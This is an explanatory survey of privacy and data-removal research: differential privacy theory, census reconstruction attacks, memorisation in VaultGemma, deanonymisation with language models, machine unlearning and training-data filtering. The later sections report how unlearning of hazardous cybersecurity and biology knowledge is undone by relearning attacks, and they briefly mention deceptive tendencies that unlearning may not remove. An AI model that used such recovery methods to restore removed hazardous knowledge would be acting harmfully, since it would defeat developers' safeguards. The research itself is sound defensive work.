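Some researchers consider the standard observer unrealistically well informed. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) argues that observers rarely know every record but one, and that protecting against those who do requires noise that makes the answers much less useful. Groce gives the example of Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. This violates differential privacy for every ε, yet an observer would need implausibly precise knowledge of millions of other users' incomes to learn one user's income from it. Groce's alternative, distributional differential privacy, counts the observer's uncertainty about the other records as part of the protection. The guarantee then depends on assuming a limit to the observer's side information, and that assumption becomes harder to defend as AI systems get better at collecting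 and combining data.

Computational differential privacy protects only against observers with limited computing power. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to train models jointly on private data, gives the usual form. The inequality has to hold only for tests that run in polynomial time, and δ includes a negligible extra chance that someone breaks the encryption, for example by guessing the key. Under this definition, an organisation could generate its noise with a pseudorandom program, even though an observer with unlimited computing power might reverse it.

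Cryptographers made public-key encryption possible by requiring security only against observers with limited computing power. Groce shows that relaxing differential privacy in a similar way gains very little when one party holds all the data.

The first covers procedures that use a standard cryptographic tool, such as a hash function, without relying on its internal code. A truly random function can replace the tool, and even an observer with unlimited computing power can't predict such a function at points they haven't looked up. The organisation can simulate the function with its own coin flips, which gives an information-theoretic guarantee with almost the same usefulness and running time.

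The second result covers any efficient procedure that outputs a fixed number of numerical answers and is judged by how close they are to the truth. Under one standard definition, a procedure is computationally private if no fast test can tell it apart from some procedure with an information-theoretic guarantee. A fast test can check whether an answer falls in a given range, so the two procedures must give nearly equal probabilities to every range. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the original procedure's answers blurs the remaining differences between individual values. This gives the procedure an information-theoretic guarantee of its own, with a negligible δ and almost no loss of accuracy. A similar proof works for the other main definition.

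These results do not rule out a gain from the computational version when the output is more complicated, such as a graph or an artificial database, or when the number of answers keeps growing. In *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues (2023) found the first task for one data holder that is possible only under the computational version. The task is artificial, and the proof depends on strong cryptographic assumptions. Roughly, the data holder must publish a program that outputs 1 for the true database and 0 for every database very different from it. An observer with unlimited computing power can try every input until the program outputs 1, and thereby recover most of the database. Scrambling the program's code can prevent a polynomial-time observer from doing the same.

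Cryptography can make a total computed with differential privacy much more accurate when several parties hold the data and don't trust each other. Hospitals can use it to compute a joint total and add noise once, as if a trusted organisation held all their records. Without cryptography, each hospital must add its own noise before sharing anything, and the errors accumulate. If the hospitals do use cryptography, their records stay private only as long as nobody can break it.

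## How have privacy guarantees held up in real data releases and models?

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that enough accurate counts reveal almost everyone's record. Statistical agencies had assumed for decades that published totals needed little protection, since a count doesn't name anyone. The US Census Bureau later tested whether an attacker could reconstruct individual records from its own tables.

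### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Suppose a database holds a yes-or-no secret for each of 1,000 people. The database's owner publishes the number of yeses in every possible group of those people, each with an error of at most 10. An observer with unlimited computing power can go through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible databases and pick any that fits every published count to within 10. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a short proof in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that the chosen database is wrong about at most 40 people.

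One of the groups consists of exactly the people whose secret is yes. The observer doesn't know which group it is, but the owner has published a count for it. That count is within 10 of the truth, and the chosen database's count for the group is within 10 of the published one, so the database's count is off by at most 20. Since everyone in the group is a yes, the database has at most 20 of them wrong. By the same reasoning, it has at most 20 of the noes wrong.

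This attack tolerates large errors, but it needs an impractically large number of counts and amount of computing. In 2008, Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin found a fast attack that needs only two well-chosen counts per person, provided the counts are much more accurate. The table shows when each attack recovers at least 90% of the secrets in a database of n people.

| | Unlimited observer | Efficient observer |
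|---|---|---|
| Counts needed | 2ⁿ (every group) | 2n |
| Error in each count must be below | n/40 | about √n/13 |
| The same limit for a million people | 25,000 | 77 |

In between, an owner who publishes more counts must add more error to each one. Both attacks work for every possible set of secrets, so they don't rely on general patterns such as the link between smoking and cancer. Differential privacy blocks both attacks, and according to the survey it needs little more noise than the attacks show is necessary.

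Revealing only that a person is in a dataset can also do harm. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a sample of a person's DNA could tell from a genetic study's published averages whether that person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then changed their rules on access to such data.

### The 2010 US census

The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, nearly 500 for each person. Many described a single census block, which can have just one resident. The Census Bureau's main protection was to swap some households' records between places before computing the statistics. It still treated the swapped records as confidential, and released only a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published the block tables made from those records with no further protection.

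In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested whether individual records could be recovered from the published tables. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every published count is a sum over records, so software that solves equations in whole numbers can search for a set of records that matches the counts.

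One block in Alabama had 16 residents. The tables show one man aged 67 to 69, who is counted as White, and no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knew that a 68-year-old man lived there could therefore learn the race and ethnicity in his record.

A second search calculated, for each block, the most that two sets of records could differ if both fitted the tables. If that maximum is zero, only one set fits, and an observer can establish this without seeing the confidential data. Only one set fitted in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Those blocks had 22 residents on average, compared with 114 in the rest. Each extra table narrows the possibilities. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the 34 tables, the number of people in blocks with a single solution fell by 14 million.

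The single solution gives ages in 38 groups rather than exact years, and it matches the swapped records rather than people's actual answers. The swapped records agreed with the actual answers for 96% of people overall, but for only 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents, where swapping had changed more.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages, and looks up each person's race and ethnicity in the rebuilt records. With a list from commercial data from around 2010, 68 million of the attacker's 166 million inferences were correct. With an accurate list taken from the census itself, 208 million of 268 million were correct.

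### Was the attack better than guessing?

The Bureau had released an earlier estimate of roughly 180 million correct re-identifications, or 58% of the population. The blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

Critics objected that the Bureau had not compared its attack with simple guessing. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found it roughly as effective as the Bureau's attack. Paul Francis made the same point with real census data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. He argued that his own demonstration wasn't an attack, because census data are supposed to support such inferences.

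The 2025 study includes two guessing methods. One always guesses the most common race and ethnicity in the block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's make-up. The table shows how often each method was right.

| People and attacker's data | Rebuilt records | Most common in block | In proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41% | 46% | 40% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 78% | 77% | 66% |
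| People who stand out, accurate data | 95% | 2.5% | 20% |

The first two rows support the critics. Neighbours tend to have the same race and ethnicity, so the large national totals are weak evidence of whether anyone's own record leaked.

The last row, the Bureau researchers' reply, covers 3.4 million people. Each differs from the majority in their block, is the only person there of their sex and age group, and lives in a block where only one set of records fits the published tables. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" for everyone is right about nine people and wrong about the Asian resident. The rebuilt records can be right about that person only because their own answers went into the tables. The attacker found a match for 2.4 million of these people and was right about 2.3 million.

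This is convincing evidence of a leak because it compares using a person's record with leaving it out, as differential privacy requires. But the 95% may overstate how confident a real attacker could be, because the researchers used confidential answers to determine who differed from their neighbours. An attacker would see only the rebuilt records, in which some people appear to stand out because the Bureau swapped their household into the block.

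Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each assigns identities differently. If so, the tables would not determine the records. That is a fair criticism for exact ages, since the rebuilt records matched people's true answers only 47% of the time when age had to be exact, compared with 92% when only the age group had to match. With age groups, however, the calculation for the 97 million people rules out any second solution. Even across the whole country, at most 20% of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped ones.

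For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. When the researchers applied that system to the 2010 data, the attacker's success rate on the people who stand out fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households would have left the success rate at 78%. Withholding risky figures under the 1980 rules would have removed up to 88% of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts.

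Desfontaines says in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose its privacy settings to keep the data useful rather than to give a strong provable guarantee. The failed attack is therefore important evidence that the system works, but it tests only one method.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The noise made some census figures noticeably less accurate, and many data users objected. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from the statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes "coarsening", which includes rounding and grouping, the preferred method and allows agencies to withhold figures as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and artificial data.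 The Census Bureau supports the change as a way to make its statistics more accurate.

Coarsening can stop a reconstruction if the agency publishes few enough figures or makes them imprecise enough. But without randomness, no useful statistic can be differentially private. Suppose an observer knows that a town has 524 women aged 52, not counting Jessie, and the agency rounds counts to the nearest ten. If it publishes 530 instead of 520, the observer learns that the count includes Jessie.

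Desfontaines expects future releases to be unsafe, far less useful, or both. The order has already caused delays. In September, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about an indefinite delay to new figures from the American Community Survey, which governments and businesses use for planning. The Bureau plans to publish a trial of its 2030 census methods in mid-2027.

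### A language model trained with differential privacy

Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

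Training repeatedly adjusts a model to fit batches of text. Google's method limits how much any one sequence can influence each adjustment, then adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. VaultGemma went through 100,000 adjustments, each based on about 518,000 sequences, and the privacy guarantee, with an ε of 2, covers all of them together.

The guarantee also has a δ of about one in nine billion. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 13 billion sequences, so a δ of that size would permit a procedure that published one random sequence in full, like the lottery in the last section. Google's training method doesn't do this, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

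Training with differential privacy made the model considerably less capable. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of a newer Google model trained without differential privacy and those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
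| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests. Some of the gap between the two Google models may come from VaultGemma's use of the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

To test VaultGemma for memorisation, Google took about a million random passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma didn't reproduce any of them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some. Given no hits in a sample that size, the true rate at which VaultGemma reproduces such passages is probably below about 3 in a million.

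### What happens when a passage is repeated

Diwan, Wang and Alabi reported a harder test in their 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and always continue the same way there. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. With five attempts allowed, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large, and larger models memorise more, so differential privacy may not account for the whole difference.

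These results don't contradict the guarantee, which weakens with each copy. Five copies raise ε from 2 to 10, and the factor e^ε from 7.4 to about 22,000. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage would continue it word for word one time in a million. Training on one copy could raise that chance to about 7 in a million, and training on five could raise it to 2.2%. With seven copies, the guarantee no longer limits the chance.

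Five copies would not explain every case. In one example, Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, and the model completed it correctly. The missing 20 characters have about 10²⁴ possible values. Under the privacy guarantee, five copies could multiply the chance of guessing them by at most 22,000 and add an allowance for δ, which also grows with the number of copies. The chance of a correct completion would still be below one in a million.

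If Google implemented the method correctly, VaultGemma almost certainly trained on more than five copies of that hash. A higher count is quite likely, because Diwan and colleagues counted copies in the Pile, not in Google's data. Sinha and colleagues also say that their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and that the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence.

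Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of its 200 answers included information that matched real people. The researchers couldn't check whether those details came from the training data.

The information people most want to keep out of a model, such as a leaked password list or instructions for a weapon, may have been copied many times. Removing duplicates helps with exact copies, but not much if hundreds of documents state the same fact in different words.

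### When only effort protects anonymity

Removing names from a dataset gives no comparable guarantee, because the remaining details may identify someone. Dwork and colleagues cite research from 2008 showing that knowing roughly when a person watched a few films could be enough to find their record in anonymised Netflix data. People who post under a false name have often been safe only because nobody would spend hours tracing them.

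Language models have greatly reduced that effort. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with the names removed. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reported that widely available models with web search linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which was sometimes enough to identify the scientist.

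Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues ran larger tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), including matching accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. In their best result, language models found the right match for 68% of accounts, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. At the same accuracy, the best method without language models found almost none. To check the matches, the researchers relied partly on accounts that their owners had publicly linked, with the links removed for the test. People who take more care to stay anonymous may be harder to find.

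People can't add noise to their old posts now, because others may already have copies. A more capable observer can return to the same data later, as with recorded RSA traffic.

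## Does deleting data from a trained model delete what was learned from it?

Deleting a document from a training set doesn't change the models already trained on it. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the document, but retraining a large language model after every deletion request costs too much. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result by editing the existing model. Developers want to use it to honour people's legal right to have their data erased, and some also hope to use it to remove dangerous knowledge.

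### The retraining standard

Unlearning is exact if the edited model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the deleted records. The standard compares distributions because training involves random choices, so even two retraining runs on the same data give different models. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, give the usual definition, which has the same form as differential privacy. For every set F of possible models,

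P[edited model is in F] ≤ e^ε × P[retrained model is in F] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If the unlearning procedure adds noise to the edited model, the comparison is with a retrained model that has had the same treatment.

This is an information-theoretic guarantee. As with differential privacy, ε and δ limit how well anyone examining the edited model can tell whether the developer deleted Alice's record or never had it.

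A model trained with differential privacy meets the standard without any editing, since no single record had much influence on it. Google's VaultGemma, for example, already meets it for the deletion of any one training sequence, with an ε of 2.

### Influence is not knowledge

The standard limits the influence of the deleted records, but a model may learn the same thing from the remaining data. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Harry Potter books in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly, from which the first fact can be inferred. A model retrained without the sentences that call them siblings could still make that inference, so a model that makes it may have unlearned those sentences perfectly. Lu and colleagues point out that retraining protects privacy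 only if the remaining data contain little information about the deleted records.

Wang and colleagues try to remove the inference too. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the unwanted one, then deletes at least one fact from every chain. In the Weasley case, it could delete the facts that Arthur and Molly are Ron's parents. It gives each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident of the fact, and chooses the set of deletions with the lowest total weight.

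This goal conflicts with the retraining standard, because a retrained model would still learn who Ron's parents are if nobody asked to delete that fact. The method also blocks only the chains of inference it finds, and a user who mentions Ron's parents in a question supplies the missing fact.

### When a deletion exposes someone

Even perfect retraining can reveal deleted data. Suppose a company publishes its total salary bill as 512,000, deletes an employee's record at their request, and publishes a new total of 447,000. The new total is what the company would have published if it had never held the record, but anyone who saw both totals can subtract to learn that the employee earned 65,000. The standard doesn't prevent this because it compares only what the company publishes after the deletion.

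The employee might accept that risk, but a deletion can also expose someone who didn't ask for one. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose five people earn 30,000, 40,000, 52,000, 58,000 and 70,000, and the company publishes the median, 52,000. If the highest earner has their record deleted, the published median falls to 46,000, halfway between 40,000 and 52,000. The highest earner can then work out that a colleague earns 40,000.

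An exact median reveals someone's salary even without a deletion, so a leak after a deletion may be due to the median itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a curator, the organisation holding the data, can perform once with differential privacy. They prove that if the curator must keep performing it accurately after each deletion, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost all the others.

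In their construction, the database contains ordinary records and some marked with a star. A fixed list of counting questions about the ordinary records is divided into batches, and the number of starred records determines which batch the curator must answer. One batch of noisy answers reveals little, but privacy losses add up across releases. The attacker controls the starred records and can force new releases by deleting them in stages, so that each retraining answers a new batch. By the end, the attacker has enough counts to use the fast reconstruction attack that Dwork and Yekhanin found in 2008.

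The number of starred records must grow with the size of the database, but it can grow as slowly as one likes. That result uses a larger δ than practitioners normally accept. With a smaller δ, the attacker needs more records, and the number needed grows faster than ln(1/δ)/ε².

The task is artificial, but Cohen and colleagues also simulate an attack on a common method that sorts points on a line into two clusters and publishes the average of each. When a deletion makes exactly one other point switch clusters, the change in the averages can reveal that point.

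They propose a definition that protects the people whose records remain. A procedure is "undeleted-safe" if someone who had only the first output and the deleted records could generate all the later outputs, with nearly the same probabilities. The later outputs then reveal nothing more about anyone else. The salary total passes, because 512,000 and 65,000 are enough to calculate 447,000. The median fails, because 52,000 and 70,000 don't determine 46,000.

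The definition places no limit on what the first output reveals, and it does not protect the deleted record. A company could address the first problem by publishing a differentially private total of its salaries, then subtracting the exact salary of each person who leaves. The remaining employees would keep their original protection, and the error in the total would not grow, however many people left. But each update would reveal the salary of the person who left. Hiding those salaries too would require an error that grows with the number of deletions.

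Some earlier definitions do protect the deleted person, by requiring that the person's data have almost no effect on what everyone else sees. Cohen and colleagues object that this requirement rules out exact totals, and even a public noticeboard from which people can remove their own messages.

### Unlearning without the remaining data

A developer may no longer have the original training data, or may want to avoid processing it again. Forget-only unlearning uses just the trained model and the records to delete. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that these may not be enough to determine the correct result.

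Suppose a program learns an exam's pass mark by taking the lowest score that passed. In one dataset the passing scores are 50, 55 and 90, and in another they are 50, 80 and 90. The program learns a pass mark of 50 from both. If someone deletes the score of 50, retraining gives 55 for the first dataset and 80 for the second. A forget-only procedure, which sees only the model and the deletion request, receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot determine which pass mark is right, however intelligent it is.

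The same reasoning gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose 100 datasets produce the same model, but retraining after the deletion would produce 100 clearly different models. Suppose also that when there is nothing to delete, the procedure leaves a model nearly unchanged at least 90% of the time. Without a requirement like this, the procedure could meet the standard by always returning the same useless model. If δ is 0, the procedure's output must be close to each of the 100 retrained models with probability at least 0.9/e^ε. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so e^ε is at least 90 and ε is at least about 4.5.

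For some methods, no finite ε is enough. One is the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with the boundary that leaves the widest gap. The points nearest the boundary determine its position, so the trained model contains nothing about the points further away. But deleting one of the nearest points can move the boundary by an amount that depends on the points further away.

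A model that supports forget-only unlearning therefore has to store more about its training data, which means it has more to leak. Suppose the pass-mark program learns from 1,000 scores, drawn from a million possible values. Ordinarily it retains about 10 bits about them. To support any 100 deletions, it must retain on the order of 1,000 bits, because each time the lowest passing score is deleted, the program reveals the next lowest. In some cases a model has to memorise the entire dataset.

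The developer can instead keep the information outside the model, though this may take a lot of storage. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires keeping the whole dataset. They propose a weaker standard, which protects against an attacker who can see everything the system still stores but not the data it has discarded. Suppose a developer trains a model on a random sample of 1,000 records and discards the rest. If someone in the sample asks for deletion, the developer retrains on the other 999. This fails the usual standard, because retraining from scratch would draw a new sample of 1,000, but neither the new model nor the stored records depend on the deleted data. The weaker standard is sensible if the discarded records are out of reach, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has a copy of them.

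### What language models retain

Most unlearning methods for language models come with no proof that they work. They train the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, or disrupt the model's internal activity when the topic comes up. Developers then check whether the model can still answer questions about the topic.

A model can pass a test of its outputs without having lost the information it was meant to forget. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs matched almost perfectly on both English and Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one, which shows that its weights still contained something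 its outputs hadn't revealed.

A new network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues developed a version that needs less computation, which partly scrambles the weights of an unlearned model and then trains it to recover the behaviour it had before the scrambling. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining.

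A model can also stop giving personal details in its answers while keeping them in its weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods for removing some of the details a model had been taught about 400 fictional people. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but auditors with access to its internals still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes it was meant to forget. The model could not have inferred one person's postcode from another's, so the information must have remained in its weights.

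### A test with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. For example, unlearning has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if the edited weights would have had the same distribution had the other year been correct. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then zero, so nobody could use the weights to do better than guessing.

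Nobody can measure that distance directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They collect facts that people can't infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and ask it about the rest. Retraining doesn't teach the model the remaining answers, so if it can now give them, they must still have been in its weights.

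As a check, they tried the same retraining on a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. It scored at most 31% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

All three unlearning methods failed to remove facts that models had learned in their original training. After retraining, the edited models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If guessing scored 25%, the original model 60%, and the edited model 53%, the edited model would have recovered 88% of the original's accuracy but only 80% of its advantage over chance. Even so, most of the information was still in the edited models.

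Two of the methods did much better on birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand, with recovery below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are easier to remove, so tests that use them would overstate how well the methods work. Hu and colleagues show that even recently taught facts can survive attempts to remove them.

### Why newer methods do better

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) explains why earlier unlearning methods were so easy to reverse. Making a model less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain by 84% as much. The unlearning had mostly damaged the general mechanisms the model uses to answer such questions. Retraining on other facts repairs those mechanisms, which also brings back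 the supposedly forgotten answers.

Their method, CIR, identifies the patterns of internal activity that many texts share and leaves them out when calculating how to change the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a similar correction to the training objective. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions that the retraining left out, where guessing would score about 25%. RMU is an older method that disrupts the model's internal activity.

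| Topic | Original model | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after | Best new method, before retraining | Best new method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of historical events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The new method also did little damage to other abilities. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to between 45.5% and 56.8%.

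This is a large improvement, and some of the remaining accuracy may not come from the forgotten facts. Sondej and Yang found that some cybersecurity questions were easy to guess, for instance because the right answer was the longest option. In another test of robust unlearning, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five topics for 1,000 steps. The model then answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three topics.

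Passing such a test does not prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that a model might store each fact in a different part of its weights, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the others. As with RSA, a more capable attacker may succeed later. The experiments also covered at most a few hundred facts per topic. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. They add that their method may not work on tendencies such as deceptiveness, because it spares patterns common to many texts, and these tendencies may depend on such patterns.

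### Traces near deleted images

Unlearning can also appear complete when a model is tested on the deleted examples, but leave traces that show up on slightly altered copies. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers by making changes to the deleted images that were too small for a person to notice. In some cases, the edited model still labelled the altered images correctly when a model retrained without the originals did not. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge.

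To measure residual knowledge, researchers make many randomly altered copies of a deleted image, then divide the edited model's rate of correct labels on those copies by the retrained model's. If the edited model gets 90 of 100 copies right and the retrained one gets 60, the ratio is 1.5. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, more than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge. Further training that penalises the model for recognising altered copies reduced the problem.

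As Hsu and colleagues argue, residual knowledge can remain even when a model satisfies the approximate standard, but the standard limits how much. Checking altered images is a way of examining the model, so the limit applies there too. Across many runs, the edited model's chance of labelling a given altered copy correctly can be at most e^ε times the retrained model's chance, plus δ. Individual models can differ more, but so can two models retrained on the same data. Most of the methods tested on CIFAR-10 had no such guarantee, and the proofs for other methods rely on assumptions that complex neural networks may not satisfy.

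## Can a model work out what was left out of its training data?

A developer can leave knowledge out of the training data instead of trying to remove it from a trained model. Researchers have tried this with hazardous biology, medicine, and everything that happened after 1930. Whether the omission keeps the knowledge out of the model depends on what the remaining data imply and what information the model is given later.

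### Independent facts and implied facts

Suppose a developer generates a password of 12 random letters and digits and keeps it offline. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and the rest of the world looks the same whichever one the generator picked, so no model can infer the password from anything it reads. A password that a person makes up is easier to guess, because people favour names and dates. Some unrecorded private events are also easier to infer than others. Drawing a card from a shuffled pack and putting it back may leave no trace of which card it was, but being at home affects a person's electricity use and their phone's location.

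Filtering out a fact that follows from a law of chemistry makes it harder to infer, but not impossible, because evidence for the law appears throughout the remaining data. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in the periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Gallium, discovered four years later, has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density 5.9 times that of water. Deleting every mention of gallium from a modern training set would still leave a model with far more evidence than Mendeleev had.

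The claim that a model cannot infer a withheld fact holds however capable the model is only if the mutual information between that fact and everything the model will ever see, including documents its tools retrieve and later conversations, is zero or provably small. For a yes-or-no fact with even prior odds, 0.01 bits of mutual information would let a perfect reasoner guess right at most about 56% of the time. A withheld law of nature plainly fails this condition, because a world with a different law would not have produced the same textbooks, recipes and fires.

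Checking documents one at a time can't establish that the training data reveals nothing about what was left out, because two documents may reveal together what neither reveals alone, like the key and ciphertext of a one-time pad. A model may also be able to get missing information by using tools. If it can try passwords on a login page, each failure rules one out, and with unlimited attempts it would find even a random password.

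The condition is easiest to prove for facts that someone deliberately randomized and kept secret. Differential privacy can also provide a small bound for a fact that appears in only one record, if the other records don't imply it.

### Piecing together a fact that no document states

Data may imply a fact that no model can extract. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can extract implied facts from their training data, an ability they call inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the evidence appears in the training data and not in the prompt.

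In one of their five tasks, they further trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance leaves a circle of possible places, a second usually leaves two points, and a third picks one of them. The data therefore determined that the city was Paris, although no document named Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. They asked the model what City 50337 was without letting it reason in writing first.

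| Task | What the training examples contained | What GPT-3.5 could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from an unknown place to distant cities | Name the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | Detect small differences in bias, though its direct answers were often wrong |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names | Write correct code for most of the simple functions |
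| Mixture of functions | Outputs from one of two functions, with no names | Identify the pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Give the right values an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing |

The model could also use what it had inferred. It gave 57% probability to the right local food for the unknown cities when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. In the coin task, telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many examples. The researchers trained 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and could tell which coin 22 of them had seen from the probabilities they gave to each answer.

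The models were unreliable, especially when the hidden structure was complicated, as with functions that combined multiplication and addition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way, since that would take much more complex reasoning. But the failures are weak evidence about what a current model could infer, because both models are now several generations old and the tests did not let them reason in writing, as current systems routinely do.

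A model can also combine what it learned in training with evidence it sees later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, but not on examples of their conversations. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of these habits, and asked for its name. After German replies, it often called itself Pangolin. It mostly failed to name the other two, and replies full of words that begin with vowels made it less likely to say Axolotl.

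A second experiment trained models in stages to use more words that begin with vowels. Models that had already learned the chatbots' descriptions increased their use of these words more than models that hadn't.

Other experiments suggest that models can describe patterns nobody has described to them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts two. A model trained on examples of insecure code described its own code as insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds generally behaved as if it lived in the 19th century.

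### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the openly documented filtering experiments discussed here. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Another version used a trained classifier in the final phase to restore documents that the blocklist had caught by mistake.

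The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about chance on that version.

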